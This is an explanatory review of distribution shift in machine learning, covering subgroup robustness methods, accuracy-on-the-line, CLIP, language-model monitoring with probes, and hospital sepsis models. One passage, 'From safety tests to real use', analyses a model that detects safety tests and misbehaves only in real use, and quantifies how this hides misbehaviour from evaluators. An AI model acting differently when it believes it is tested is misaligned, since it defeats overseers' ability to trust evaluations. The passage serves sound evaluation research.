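4. Keep the rules that describe patients on whom performance is significantly below the threshold, after correcting for the number of rules, and drop those with small effects.

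The researchers applied AFISP to a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. They used 60,998 encounters at five Johns Hopkins hospitals and 91 characteristics, mostly other illnesses. The model's AUROC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 on the worst 5%. The threshold was 0.944, the AUROC of a baseline model, and performance fell below it on the worst 10%. From that subsample AFISP extracted 13 subgroups, including these:

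| Subgroup | Patients | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anemia and nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 (0.79–0.87) |
| Sepsis and anemia | 606 | 0.85 (0.82–0.88) |
| Sepsis | 1,361 | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |
| Transferred from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) |

Nine of the 13 subgroups combine two characteristics, so an analyst who checked one characteristic at a time would have missed them. But eight of the 13 involve nonspecific lung disease or acute respiratory failure, so there are fewer than 13 separate problems.

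A model can have a low AUROC within a subgroup because those patients are harder to rank, not because the model is flawed. Across all patients, a model can score well by ranking severely ill people above mildly ill ones. Most patients with sepsis are severely ill, so any model would find it harder to rank them. To see how much of the gap they could correct, the researchers retrained the model with more patients from the worst subgroup, keeping the number of other patients the same. With 2,000 patients from the subgroup, its AUROC rose to about the level of many of the other 12 subgroups, and the overall AUROC rose too. A shortage of data therefore explained at least part of the gap.

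Slice Finder, which checked all 34,716 descriptions of up to two characteristics, found 748 poorly performing subgroups, including all 13 that AFISP found. In 50 runs on artificial data with one known bad subgroup, Slice Finder found that subgroup 94.6% of the time and AFISP 83.4%. Exhaustive search is more thorough, but someone has to read 748 overlapping descriptions, and allowing three characteristics would mean checking about 3 million descriptions.

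### Implausible worst cases

In the invented example, the worst 10% of patients consists of 10 ill patients, all untested, and 90 healthy patients, all tested. The error rate in this group is 33%, but no hospital orders tests this way. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) objects to worst-case subsamples for this reason. In its simulation, doctors test 73% of ill patients and 27% of healthy ones, but every worst-case subsample smaller than 27% also contains only untested ill patients and tested healthy ones. An analyst who can choose only the size of the subsample has little control over what it contains.

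They propose describing the change with a few parameters instead. In the simulation, the new probability of a test is

P(test | Y) = σ(current log-odds + δ₀ + δ₁Y),

where Y is 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. Changing δ₀ raises or lowers testing for everyone, and δ₁ changes it further for the ill. The analyst sets limits on both, finds the worst case within them, and shows it to doctors. If they find it unrealistic, the analyst tightens the limits and repeats the search. The model in the simulation was originally 75% accurate.

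| Limits | Worst case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | All healthy patients tested, no ill ones | 16% |
| δ₁ between −1 and 1 | Nobody tested | 50% |
| δ₁ = 0, δ₀ between −1.05 and 1.05 | Testing falls from 50% to 30% of patients | 69% |

The same model can look disastrous or only slightly affected, depending on how much change the limits allow. If the limits are too tight, they can exclude the change that actually happens, and Thams and colleagues warn that the result would then be too optimistic. They regard the two methods as complementary. An analyst who doesn't know what will change could start with a worst-case subsample to see which variables matter, then use parameters to examine realistic changes in them.

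Searching for the worst case becomes difficult when there are many parameters. Thams and colleagues simplify the search by approximating the expected loss with a quadratic function of the parameters, and they estimate this function from source data. They tested the method on artificial pictures of faces, with 31 parameters for features such as baldness and glasses. Using the approximation, they found small shifts that lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. In 96% of simulations, these shifts did more damage than those found by searching over reweighted data.

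For the largest shifts tested, the quadratic approximation predicted 47% accuracy when the true figure was 65%. Reweighting the source data to match the same shifts predicted 63%. The approximation is therefore better for finding a damaging shift than for estimating how far accuracy falls.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains a model f to minimize max_g R_g(f), the risk in its worst group. During training, the algorithm gives more weight to groups with a high current loss. It needs a group label for every training example, but not for inputs after deployment.

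In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested group DRO on three datasets. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" usually accompany a contradiction. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

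| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full length | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, full length | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

The fully trained ordinary network had an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds but only 60.0% on the worst group. With full-length training, group DRO gave a clear improvement only on Waterbirds. A large network can fit every training example, so the group weights lose their effect, just as importance weights do. Stopping early leaves some training errors, and group DRO then affects which groups have them. Its average accuracy was up to 3 points lower than that of ordinary training stopped at the same point.

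In a Waterbirds network with a strong penalty on large parameters, accuracy on the smallest group was still 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Group DRO can also put too much weight on a group whose labels are mostly noise, because that group's loss stays high whatever the model learns.

Balancing the data may work as well as more complex methods. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, either discarded data until the groups or classes were equally large, or gave more weight to the small ones. Both approaches matched the best specialised methods, trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. Equalising the four Waterbirds groups by discarding data leaves only 224 images, but *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves for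 linear classifiers that discarding data can reduce worst-group error when extreme feature values are common.

Last-layer retraining, from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), trains a network normally, freezes its features, and fits a new final layer to group-balanced data. It works if the network has learned features of both the bird and the background, because in balanced data the background no longer helps predict the label. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) fits the final layer to examples that the rest of the network was not trained on, and reports results that compare well with those of group DRO.

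If the training data have no group labels, a developer can use a model's errors as a substitute. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains an ordinary model, then trains a second one with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. On Waterbirds, many of these examples are probably waterbirds on land, but mislabelled photographs would get extra weight too. The method still needs group labels for a small validation set.

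### How much the methods help

Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, training over 10,000 models. The table gives worst-group accuracy when neither the training nor the validation data had group labels. Methods that need group labels used class labels instead. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR are collections of chest X-rays, and Living-17 again tests networks on new kinds of animal.

| Method | Waterbirds | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | Living-17 | Average of all 12 |
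|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 41.7% | 68.6% | 27.7% | 59.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 60.4% | 64.9% | 28.3% | 60.1% |
| Balanced sampling | 70.0% | 74.3% | 67.5% | 31.4% | 64.3% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 74.7% | 67.4% | 31.1% | 64.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.0% | 75.8% | 67.1% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

Last-layer retraining on balanced data had the best average, but all of its gain over ordinary training came from four datasets. How much it helped depended on why a group did badly. It raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points where a misleading feature, such as the background, was correlated with the label, and by 11.9 points where one class was rare. It made no difference where a group was merely rare, and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points where test groups were missing from training.

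The choice of which trained network to keep mattered more than the choice of method. Yang and colleagues compared, on six datasets, ways of choosing a network without group labels. Keeping the network with the best accuracy on its worst class lowered worst-group accuracy by only 1.8 points compared with the best possible choice. Keeping the one with the best overall accuracy lowered it by 15 points on average and by 31 on CheXpert.

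High worst-group accuracy can come with many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a model detects 60 of them with 45 false alarms. If the groups are the ill and the healthy, its worst-group accuracy is 60%, and 57% of its alarms are correct (its precision). A model that detects 85 with 135 false alarms has a worst-group accuracy of 85%, but only 39% of its alarms are correct. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision in their worst class.

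Group labels help a lot in some cases and not at all in others. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists results for group DRO with group labels of 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 74.5% on CheXpert. Without group labels, the figures from Yang and colleagues are 73.1%, 68.3% and 74.7%. The Waterbirds and CelebA experiments also differed in other ways, but on CheXpert balancing the classes seems to have been enough.

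Recent methods try to estimate the missing group labels. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports an average worst-group accuracy of 72.6% on five tabular datasets with estimated groups, compared with 73.7% for the same method with true groups and 71.8% for group DRO with true groups. These differences are small for averages of three runs, but they suggest that estimating the groups can work nearly as well as knowing them. Papers also differ in what they mean by "without group labels". *ProME* (2026) trains its networks without group labels but fits a group-balanced classifier to each candidate network when choosing among them.

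A team that can collect more data must decide which groups to collect from. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) compared adding data evenly across groups with choosing groups by their estimated effect on accuracy. Choosing by estimated effect gave higher worst-group accuracy in all 12 combinations of dataset and settings.

All of these methods assume that the mix of people or objects within each group stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this assumption by changing the composition of the smallest group. Most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and one that had been among the best lost about 35% on CelebA. High worst-group accuracy may therefore not hold at a new hospital, for example, if its elderly patients have different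 illnesses from the old hospital's.

### Fairness in a new clinic

A difference in accuracy between age groups or sexes is also a question of fairness. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on 12,024 cases from 17 American sites. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on new cases from those sites and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

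To test what had changed, they took each variable in a simple causal graph, reweighted the data so that the variable's causes had the same distribution in both places, and checked whether the variable still differed. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 against 40. Three conditions also differed in frequency among patients of the same age and sex, and the images differed even when condition, age and sex were the same.

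Some fairness measures still hold under simpler shifts. Equalized odds, for example, requires the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in every group. These rates stay the same if the distribution of inputs given the label and the group does not change, so a model that is fair in this sense stays fair when only the age mix changes. The Colombian images did not meet this condition, because their distribution given the label and the group was different.

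Correcting unfairness in the source can make it worse in the target. In a second study, Schrouff and colleagues predicted which intensive-care patients would stay more than three days, training on general units and testing on cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both, but patients aged 45 to 64 were at a disadvantage in the general units and at an advantage in the cardiac ones. Adjusting the predictions to equalise the odds across age groups in the general units reduced the gap there to 0.8 points but increased it to 11.4 points in the cardiac units.

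### Small, numerous and missing groups

An accuracy estimate for a small subgroup is imprecise. If a test set contains 50 members of a subgroup and the model is right for 80% of them, the 95% confidence interval extends about 11 points in each direction. Estimates for worst-case subsamples are also imprecise, because their variance grows with 1/s². Smoothing in the model for μ can also hide a rare group with a high loss, so the estimate may be too optimistic for very small subsamples.

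Checking many subgroups produces false discoveries. Suppose a model is 90% accurate in each of 200 separate subgroups, and the test set has 50 people from each. There is an 85% chance that at least one subgroup will appear less than 80% accurate. A correction for the number of tests, such as Bonferroni's, limits false discoveries but makes real differences harder to detect. It also doesn't account for the search that suggested the subgroups, unless the analyst tests them on different people.

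None of these methods can help with groups that are missing from the data. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) compares a version of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird in 95% of training images with one in which it always matches. Worst-group accuracy fell from 64.9% to 46.4% for ordinary training. It fell from 79.1% to 61.5% for LfF, a method that gives more weight to examples that contradict the shortcut, of which the second version has none.

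A search for weak subgroups, such as AFISP, also cannot find a subgroup that is missing from the evaluation data. If a model does badly on patients with HIV but the data include none, its AUROC may stay high even on the 5% of evaluated patients on whom it does worst.

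## Models trained on very broad data

Developers can train a model on data so varied that few settings are new to it, instead of correcting it for each new setting. Some models trained this way lose much less accuracy under shift than older models. They may have learned relations that hold in unfamiliar settings, or their training data may already have included the settings they were tested on. In the second case, shift remains a problem in any setting the data left out.

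### Accuracy on the line

Even a carefully recreated test set can differ enough from the original to lower accuracy. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Every model did worse on the new images. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 3 to 15 percentage points.

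Sampling error could explain only about one point of this. Another possible cause was that researchers had tuned their models on the original test images for a decade, which would inflate the scores. In that case the newest models should have gained little on the new images. In fact the results closely followed two straight lines:

new accuracy = 1.69 × (original accuracy) − 72.7% for CIFAR-10, and 1.11 × (original accuracy) − 20.2% for ImageNet.

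Each point of accuracy gained on the original images came with a gain of more than a point on the new ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The remaining explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet images.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such lines in more than 3,000 models. They applied Φ⁻¹ to both accuracies, as the agreement method for estimating accuracy without labels does. The table gives R², the share of the variation in target accuracy that the line explains.

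| Source and target | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and a re-creation | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet and its re-creation | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, earlier and later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, pretrained networks | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, no pretraining | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing the size of a network, its training time or the amount of source data moved it along the line but not off it.

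A simple model shows how a line can arise. Suppose two equally common classes have inputs that follow normal distributions centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖). Let the shift multiply μ by α, multiply σ by γ, and move the centres by β in a random direction Δ. Then

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + (β/γσ) (θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

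With many features, a random direction is almost at right angles to θ, so the last term is close to zero and the relationship is nearly a line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier with 95% source accuracy has 87.5% target accuracy, and one with 99% source accuracy has 94.8%.

### Where the line breaks

The derivation requires that the shift preserve the shape of the data's spread and that the classifier be independent of the shift's direction. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images changes the shape of their spread, and the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44, compared with 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. The line also failed for tissue slides from different hospitals. Among networks with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

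Concept shift is a more serious exception. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 22 algorithms, each in 200 configurations, on census and traffic data. They estimated how much of each drop in accuracy came from concept shift by comparing accuracy on the training and target data for inputs common in both.

| Source and target | Share of loss due to concept shift | R² |
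|---|---|---|
| Taxi journeys, New York to Bogotá | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 89% | 0.19 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 0% | 0.84 |

The fit was good only where concept shift was small, though it did not always worsen as concept shift's share of the accuracy loss grew. Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of settings, and concept shift caused most of the loss in at least 80% of them. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing columns cause the concept shift. A photograph usually contains what a person needs to label it, but a census record does not show local wages, so two people with identical records, one in California and one in Puerto Rico, can have different chances of a high income.

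Adding information about each place might correct this, though adding more Californian records cannot. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) proposes using a language model to convert each record into numbers. The model can also be given a description of the place. The paper tests this method on 7,650 pairs of settings.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relation, so that the models that do best in the source do worst in the target. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) reports a reversal in fake-news detection. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, had perfect average precision on familiar data. On new topics, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on real and fake news, was 61%, compared with 95% for a simple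 linear model. On articles from a later period, the transformer stayed slightly ahead, so neither model was more robust in general.

### Effective robustness

Where a line does exist, it gives a fairer measure of robustness than target accuracy alone. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defines the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = (target accuracy of f) − β(source accuracy of f),

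where β is the line fitted to ordinary models. On the ImageNet line above, a model with 75% source accuracy should reach 63% on the new images. If it reaches 69%, its effective robustness is 6 points.

A model can have high effective robustness even if a new training method has made it less accurate on both source and target data. Suppose the method lowers source accuracy from 75% to 65% and target accuracy from 63% to 56%. The line predicts a target accuracy of 52% at the new source accuracy, so the model's effective robustness is 4 points. The 2020 paper therefore also reports relative robustness, the change in target accuracy due to the method, which is −7 points here. None of the paper's 204 ImageNet models did very well on both measures.

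### What made CLIP robust

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image network and a text network, trained on 400 million web images to match each image with its caption. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". On the re-created ImageNet test set, CLIP models lost about 6 points of accuracy, while most ImageNet models lost 12.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested the possible causes separately:

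- **Captions.** They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet images. A network trained on these captions was no more robust than one trained on the same images with ordinary class labels.
- **The matching loss.** Networks trained on ImageNet with similar losses had little or no effective robustness.
- **The wording of the phrases.** In over a hundred experiments, changing the phrases raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy.
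- **The images.** They trained a network on 15 million varied images from the photo site Flickr without using a language model. It was about as robust as CLIP trained on the same images with captions.

Earlier work had found that changing the size of the training set moves models along the line, so size was already an unlikely cause. The remaining possible cause was the variety of the images.

Varied training data could help by teaching more general features or by including the kinds of image in the tests. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) supported the first explanation, because accuracy barely fell when the training set excluded the images most similar to the test images. But excluding near-copies of particular sketches leaves many other sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues,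 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, around 11 million, were drawings, paintings or similar renditions.

They then trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, and used it to build training sets of 57 million web images with different contents. The table gives the accuracy of CLIP models trained on these sets. The researchers had removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets.

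| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions was less than half as high when the training data contained none. The filter that selected photographs also removed many ambiguous images, such as collages, but the second row shows that adding only renditions restored accuracy. Photographs helped somewhat, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

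The researchers conclude that web-scale training creates an illusion of generalisation to new domains. That seems right for sketches and paintings, at least for networks of this size. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, but 57 million is still far fewer than the 400 million used to train CLIP.

### Images that the web does not contain

ImageNet-C, the standard test of distorted images, uses blur, noise and compression, all of which are common online. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six distortions that should be rare online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. The table gives results for a large network, trained as a CLIP model and then on ImageNet, which classified 99.8% of undistorted images correctly.

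| Distortion | Accuracy | After training on the distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |

The last column shows that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify most of them. The scores are low partly because the researchers made the strongest distortions severe enough that either people or a standard network could only guess.

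They also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models roughly matched the best person on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and did far better on the other three distortions. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead on such tests. Broad training has therefore improved performance on images that the models had probably not been trained on, though it has not made them immune to distortion. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

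Adding the missing cases to the training data can lower a model's accuracy on other cases. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) trained two models that take images and text as input, using examples where a familiar correlation is misleading. As the share of such examples grew, the models improved on kinds of misleading correlation absent from their training data, but their accuracy on ordinary images fell.

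### What "out of distribution" means for a language model

Developers of the leading language models mostly do not publish their training text, and it covers so many subjects that calling a prompt "in distribution" has no clear meaning. Researchers have used at least three definitions. Which definition is used changes how three invented prompts to a shop's AI assistant are classified. The shop fine-tuned the assistant (trained it further) on customers' questions about their orders.

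| Prompt | Absent from the training text | Unlikely under the model | Unlike the fine-tuning prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is parcel 7Q4-88213?" | Yes | Yes, because of the number | No |
| A famous poem, pasted without comment | No | No | Yes |
| "What rate of sales tax do I pay?", after the rate has changed | No | No | No |

The assistant is most likely to get the third prompt wrong, but that prompt doesn't meet any of the definitions, because the change in the tax rate is a concept shift, meaning that the correct answer to the same question has changed.

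If an input counts as out of distribution whenever its exact wording is absent from the training text, almost every long prompt qualifies. Requiring a whole topic or style to be absent is closer to the usual meaning, but checking this requires access to the text. Researchers can do so with small models. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained one only on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no spelling mistakes, so a misspelt word was out of distribution. It would not be for a model trained on the web, where misspellings are common. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that take images and text, estimated how much its images overlapped with published training data, and concluded with 95% confidence that the overlap was at most 5% for at least 90% of open models. For closed models, it can argue only by analogy with the open ones.

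The usual measure of how unlikely a text is under a model is perplexity,

exp[−(1/n) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens)],

where tokens are the words or parts of words that the model processes. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. This has the same weakness as image likelihood. A prompt that repeats one word 500 times is very strange, but its perplexity is low because each repetition is easy to predict.

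The third definition is the easiest to apply, since a company knows what data it used for fine-tuning. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) applied it to WildChat, a collection of a million real prompts to OpenAI models. They fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts from one period, user group or place, and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o judged whether their answers were better than those of a model trained on the same kind of prompts as the test prompts.

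The shift was measured with perplexity and MAUVE, which compares numerical representations of two sets of texts and equals 1 when they match. Random splits of the data had a MAUVE score of 0.96.

| What changed | MAUVE | Lost to the rival | Beat the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 88% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Perplexity stayed closer to its value for random splits than MAUVE did, perhaps because pretraining had already made most of the prompts predictable. A team relying on perplexity could therefore have missed shifts that MAUVE detected.

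The paper's headline figure, a 73% average loss, is the share of comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy. MAUVE was also a poor guide to harm, because it showed smaller differences between user groups than between periods, yet models lost twice as often in the user-group comparisons. This may be partly because, in the comparison over time, the rival model's training period included the other model's. WildChat also contains answers from several OpenAI models, so the fine-tuned models may have learned from answers of different quality as well as from different prompts.

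Other researchers call a prompt out of distribution if it differs from the other prompts in their experiment. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) counts a 128-word passage from a Harry Potter book as out of distribution because the other passages in the experiment had 10 to 64 words. This definition is clear, but the language model may still have read passages of that length in training. A claim that a prompt is out of distribution is therefore meaningful only with a stated reference sample.

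### Flagging likely errors

As with image classifiers, a monitor can predict errors instead of novelty, which avoids having to define what counts as novel. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the language model's internal activations. But the probe also learns from a limited sample, so it too can fail under shift.

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's program was correct, then tested them on a programming language they had not been trained on. Their AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.78 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.85 to 0.70 for gpt-oss. On the training languages, the probes had clearly outperformed the model's own confidence as a predictor. On the new language, their lead was about 0.05 for Qwen3-Coder and had disappeared for gpt-oss.

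The probes had mostly learned which problems were hard. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe applied after the model had processed the problem but before it had written any code scored 0.89. A probe that used the finished program scored 0.90 overall, but only 0.62 at telling correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem. Such a probe can warn a programmer that a task is difficult but is little help in choosing between two solutions.

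*Legible Failures* (2026) had better results with a narrower kind of error, in which a model mixes up which fact in the prompt belongs to which person or thing. A probe fitted once and left unchanged beat the model's confidence on all six models under each of three shifts, such as new names or new distracting text, by an average of 0.10. With two shifts at once, it still beat the model's confidence on five of the six.

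Input length is another common shift. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations. A team that tests a probe only on short, single questions may therefore overestimate how well it will work in use.

### When the provider changes the model

A company that uses a language model over the internet does not control it. The provider can replace the model or change the hidden instructions that precede each prompt, while customers keep asking the same questions. The distribution P(X, Y) is then unchanged, but the model f has become f′, and the risk changes by

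E_P[L(Y, f′(X)) − L(Y, f(X))].

This can be detected by testing the outputs but not the inputs, and an output test cannot distinguish a change in the model from a change in the customers.

Sending the same prompts at regular intervals separates the two. Suppose a company keeps 500 prompts with known answers, and accuracy falls from 90% to 85% because 40 answers change from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. If the model had not changed, both kinds of switch would be equally likely, even if its answers vary at random, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times. If the company instead drew 500 new prompts each time, a 5-point difference would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so repeating the prompts gives stronger evidence.

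The fixed prompts gradually stop resembling what customers ask, so the company also needs recent ones. If the prompts and answers get into the provider's training data, accuracy on them can rise without any improvement on other prompts.

Changing a language model can also cause an ordinary distribution shift in systems that use its output. If a company trained a classifier on a language model's summaries of customer complaints, a new version that writes shorter summaries changes the classifier's inputs, even though the complaints are the same. Similarly, when one language model grades another, a change of judge can lower the scores even though the graded model is the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists changes in the judge among the shifts that affect language models, and treats the scoring rule as part of the test distribution.

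### From safety tests to real use

Test results predict a model's behaviour in use only as far as the tests resemble that use, and success on one unfamiliar test may not carry over to another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compared language models' scores on several shifted test sets, controlling for accuracy on familiar data. Scores were positively correlated for some pairs of test sets and negatively correlated for others. The same pair could also be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another.

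A model may also recognise that it is in a safety test. The scenario might involve an invented company, a very short history or an unusually convenient opportunity to break a rule. If the model behaves differently when it sees such signs, they act as an input feature present in every test but absent from real use. The tests then do not cover the support of real use, however realistic they are otherwise.

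Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it classifies as real use and never in those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies all real use and 90% of test scenarios, it will misbehave in 1% of real use but only 0.1% of test scenarios. A set of 1,000 test scenarios then has a 37% chance of revealing no misbehaviour. If the model classifies every test scenario correctly, it will never misbehave in testing, however many scenarios are run.

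A model that recognises a test may still behave as it does elsewhere. But the tester cannot confirm this from the results, because a model that behaves well only in tests it recognises would get the same results as one that behaves well everywhere.

Under a standard bound, a fixed model's rate of any behaviour can be higher in use than in tests by at most the total variation distance between the test and use distributions. This distance equals 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy of the best possible classifier at telling tests from real use, given equal numbers of each. If a is 55%, the rate in use could be up to 10 points higher. To guarantee a difference of at most 1 point, tests would have to match use so closely that a was no more than 50.5%. Testers can never be sure that a is this low, because a better classifier than theirs may exist.

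The bound describes the worst case, and the actual difference may be far smaller. But a clean test result cannot rule out rare misbehaviour in use without an assumption about how the model responds to signs of testing. Building test scenarios from real conversations brings the test distribution closer to the one in use. Reviewing a random sample of real conversations avoids the difference altogether. If 3,000 of them contain no misbehaviour, the rate during the sampled period was below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This works only if reviewers can recognise misbehaviour, and the result applies only to the model version and users in the sample.

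## What monitoring has caught and missed in hospitals and elsewhere

In the best-documented failures of deployed models, people working with the model noticed the problem, or researchers found it later by comparing predictions with outcomes. Researchers have mostly tested automatic shift detectors on past data, where they already knew what had changed.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that supplies record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis. It scores each patient every 15 minutes, and the hospital alerts staff when a score reaches a chosen threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

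*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%, and the AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 183 of the cases it caught were patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so doctors rarely learned anything new from its alerts.

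The lower figure reflects different labels for sepsis, and does not mean that the model had declined since its release. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies, and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. Comparing Epic's inputs with Michigan's could not have revealed this difference in labels. An outside team found it by using its own labels, and the results appeared three years after the model's release.

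Later evaluations found that performance varied widely between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled results from 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. It attributes 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance, although even modest differences can produce a percentage that high in samples this large. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital therefore cannot rely on the pooled AUROC to predict its own.

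In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust with their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it over 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The table compares the model's performance across the four health systems at the threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases.

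| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because they began before the model had a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

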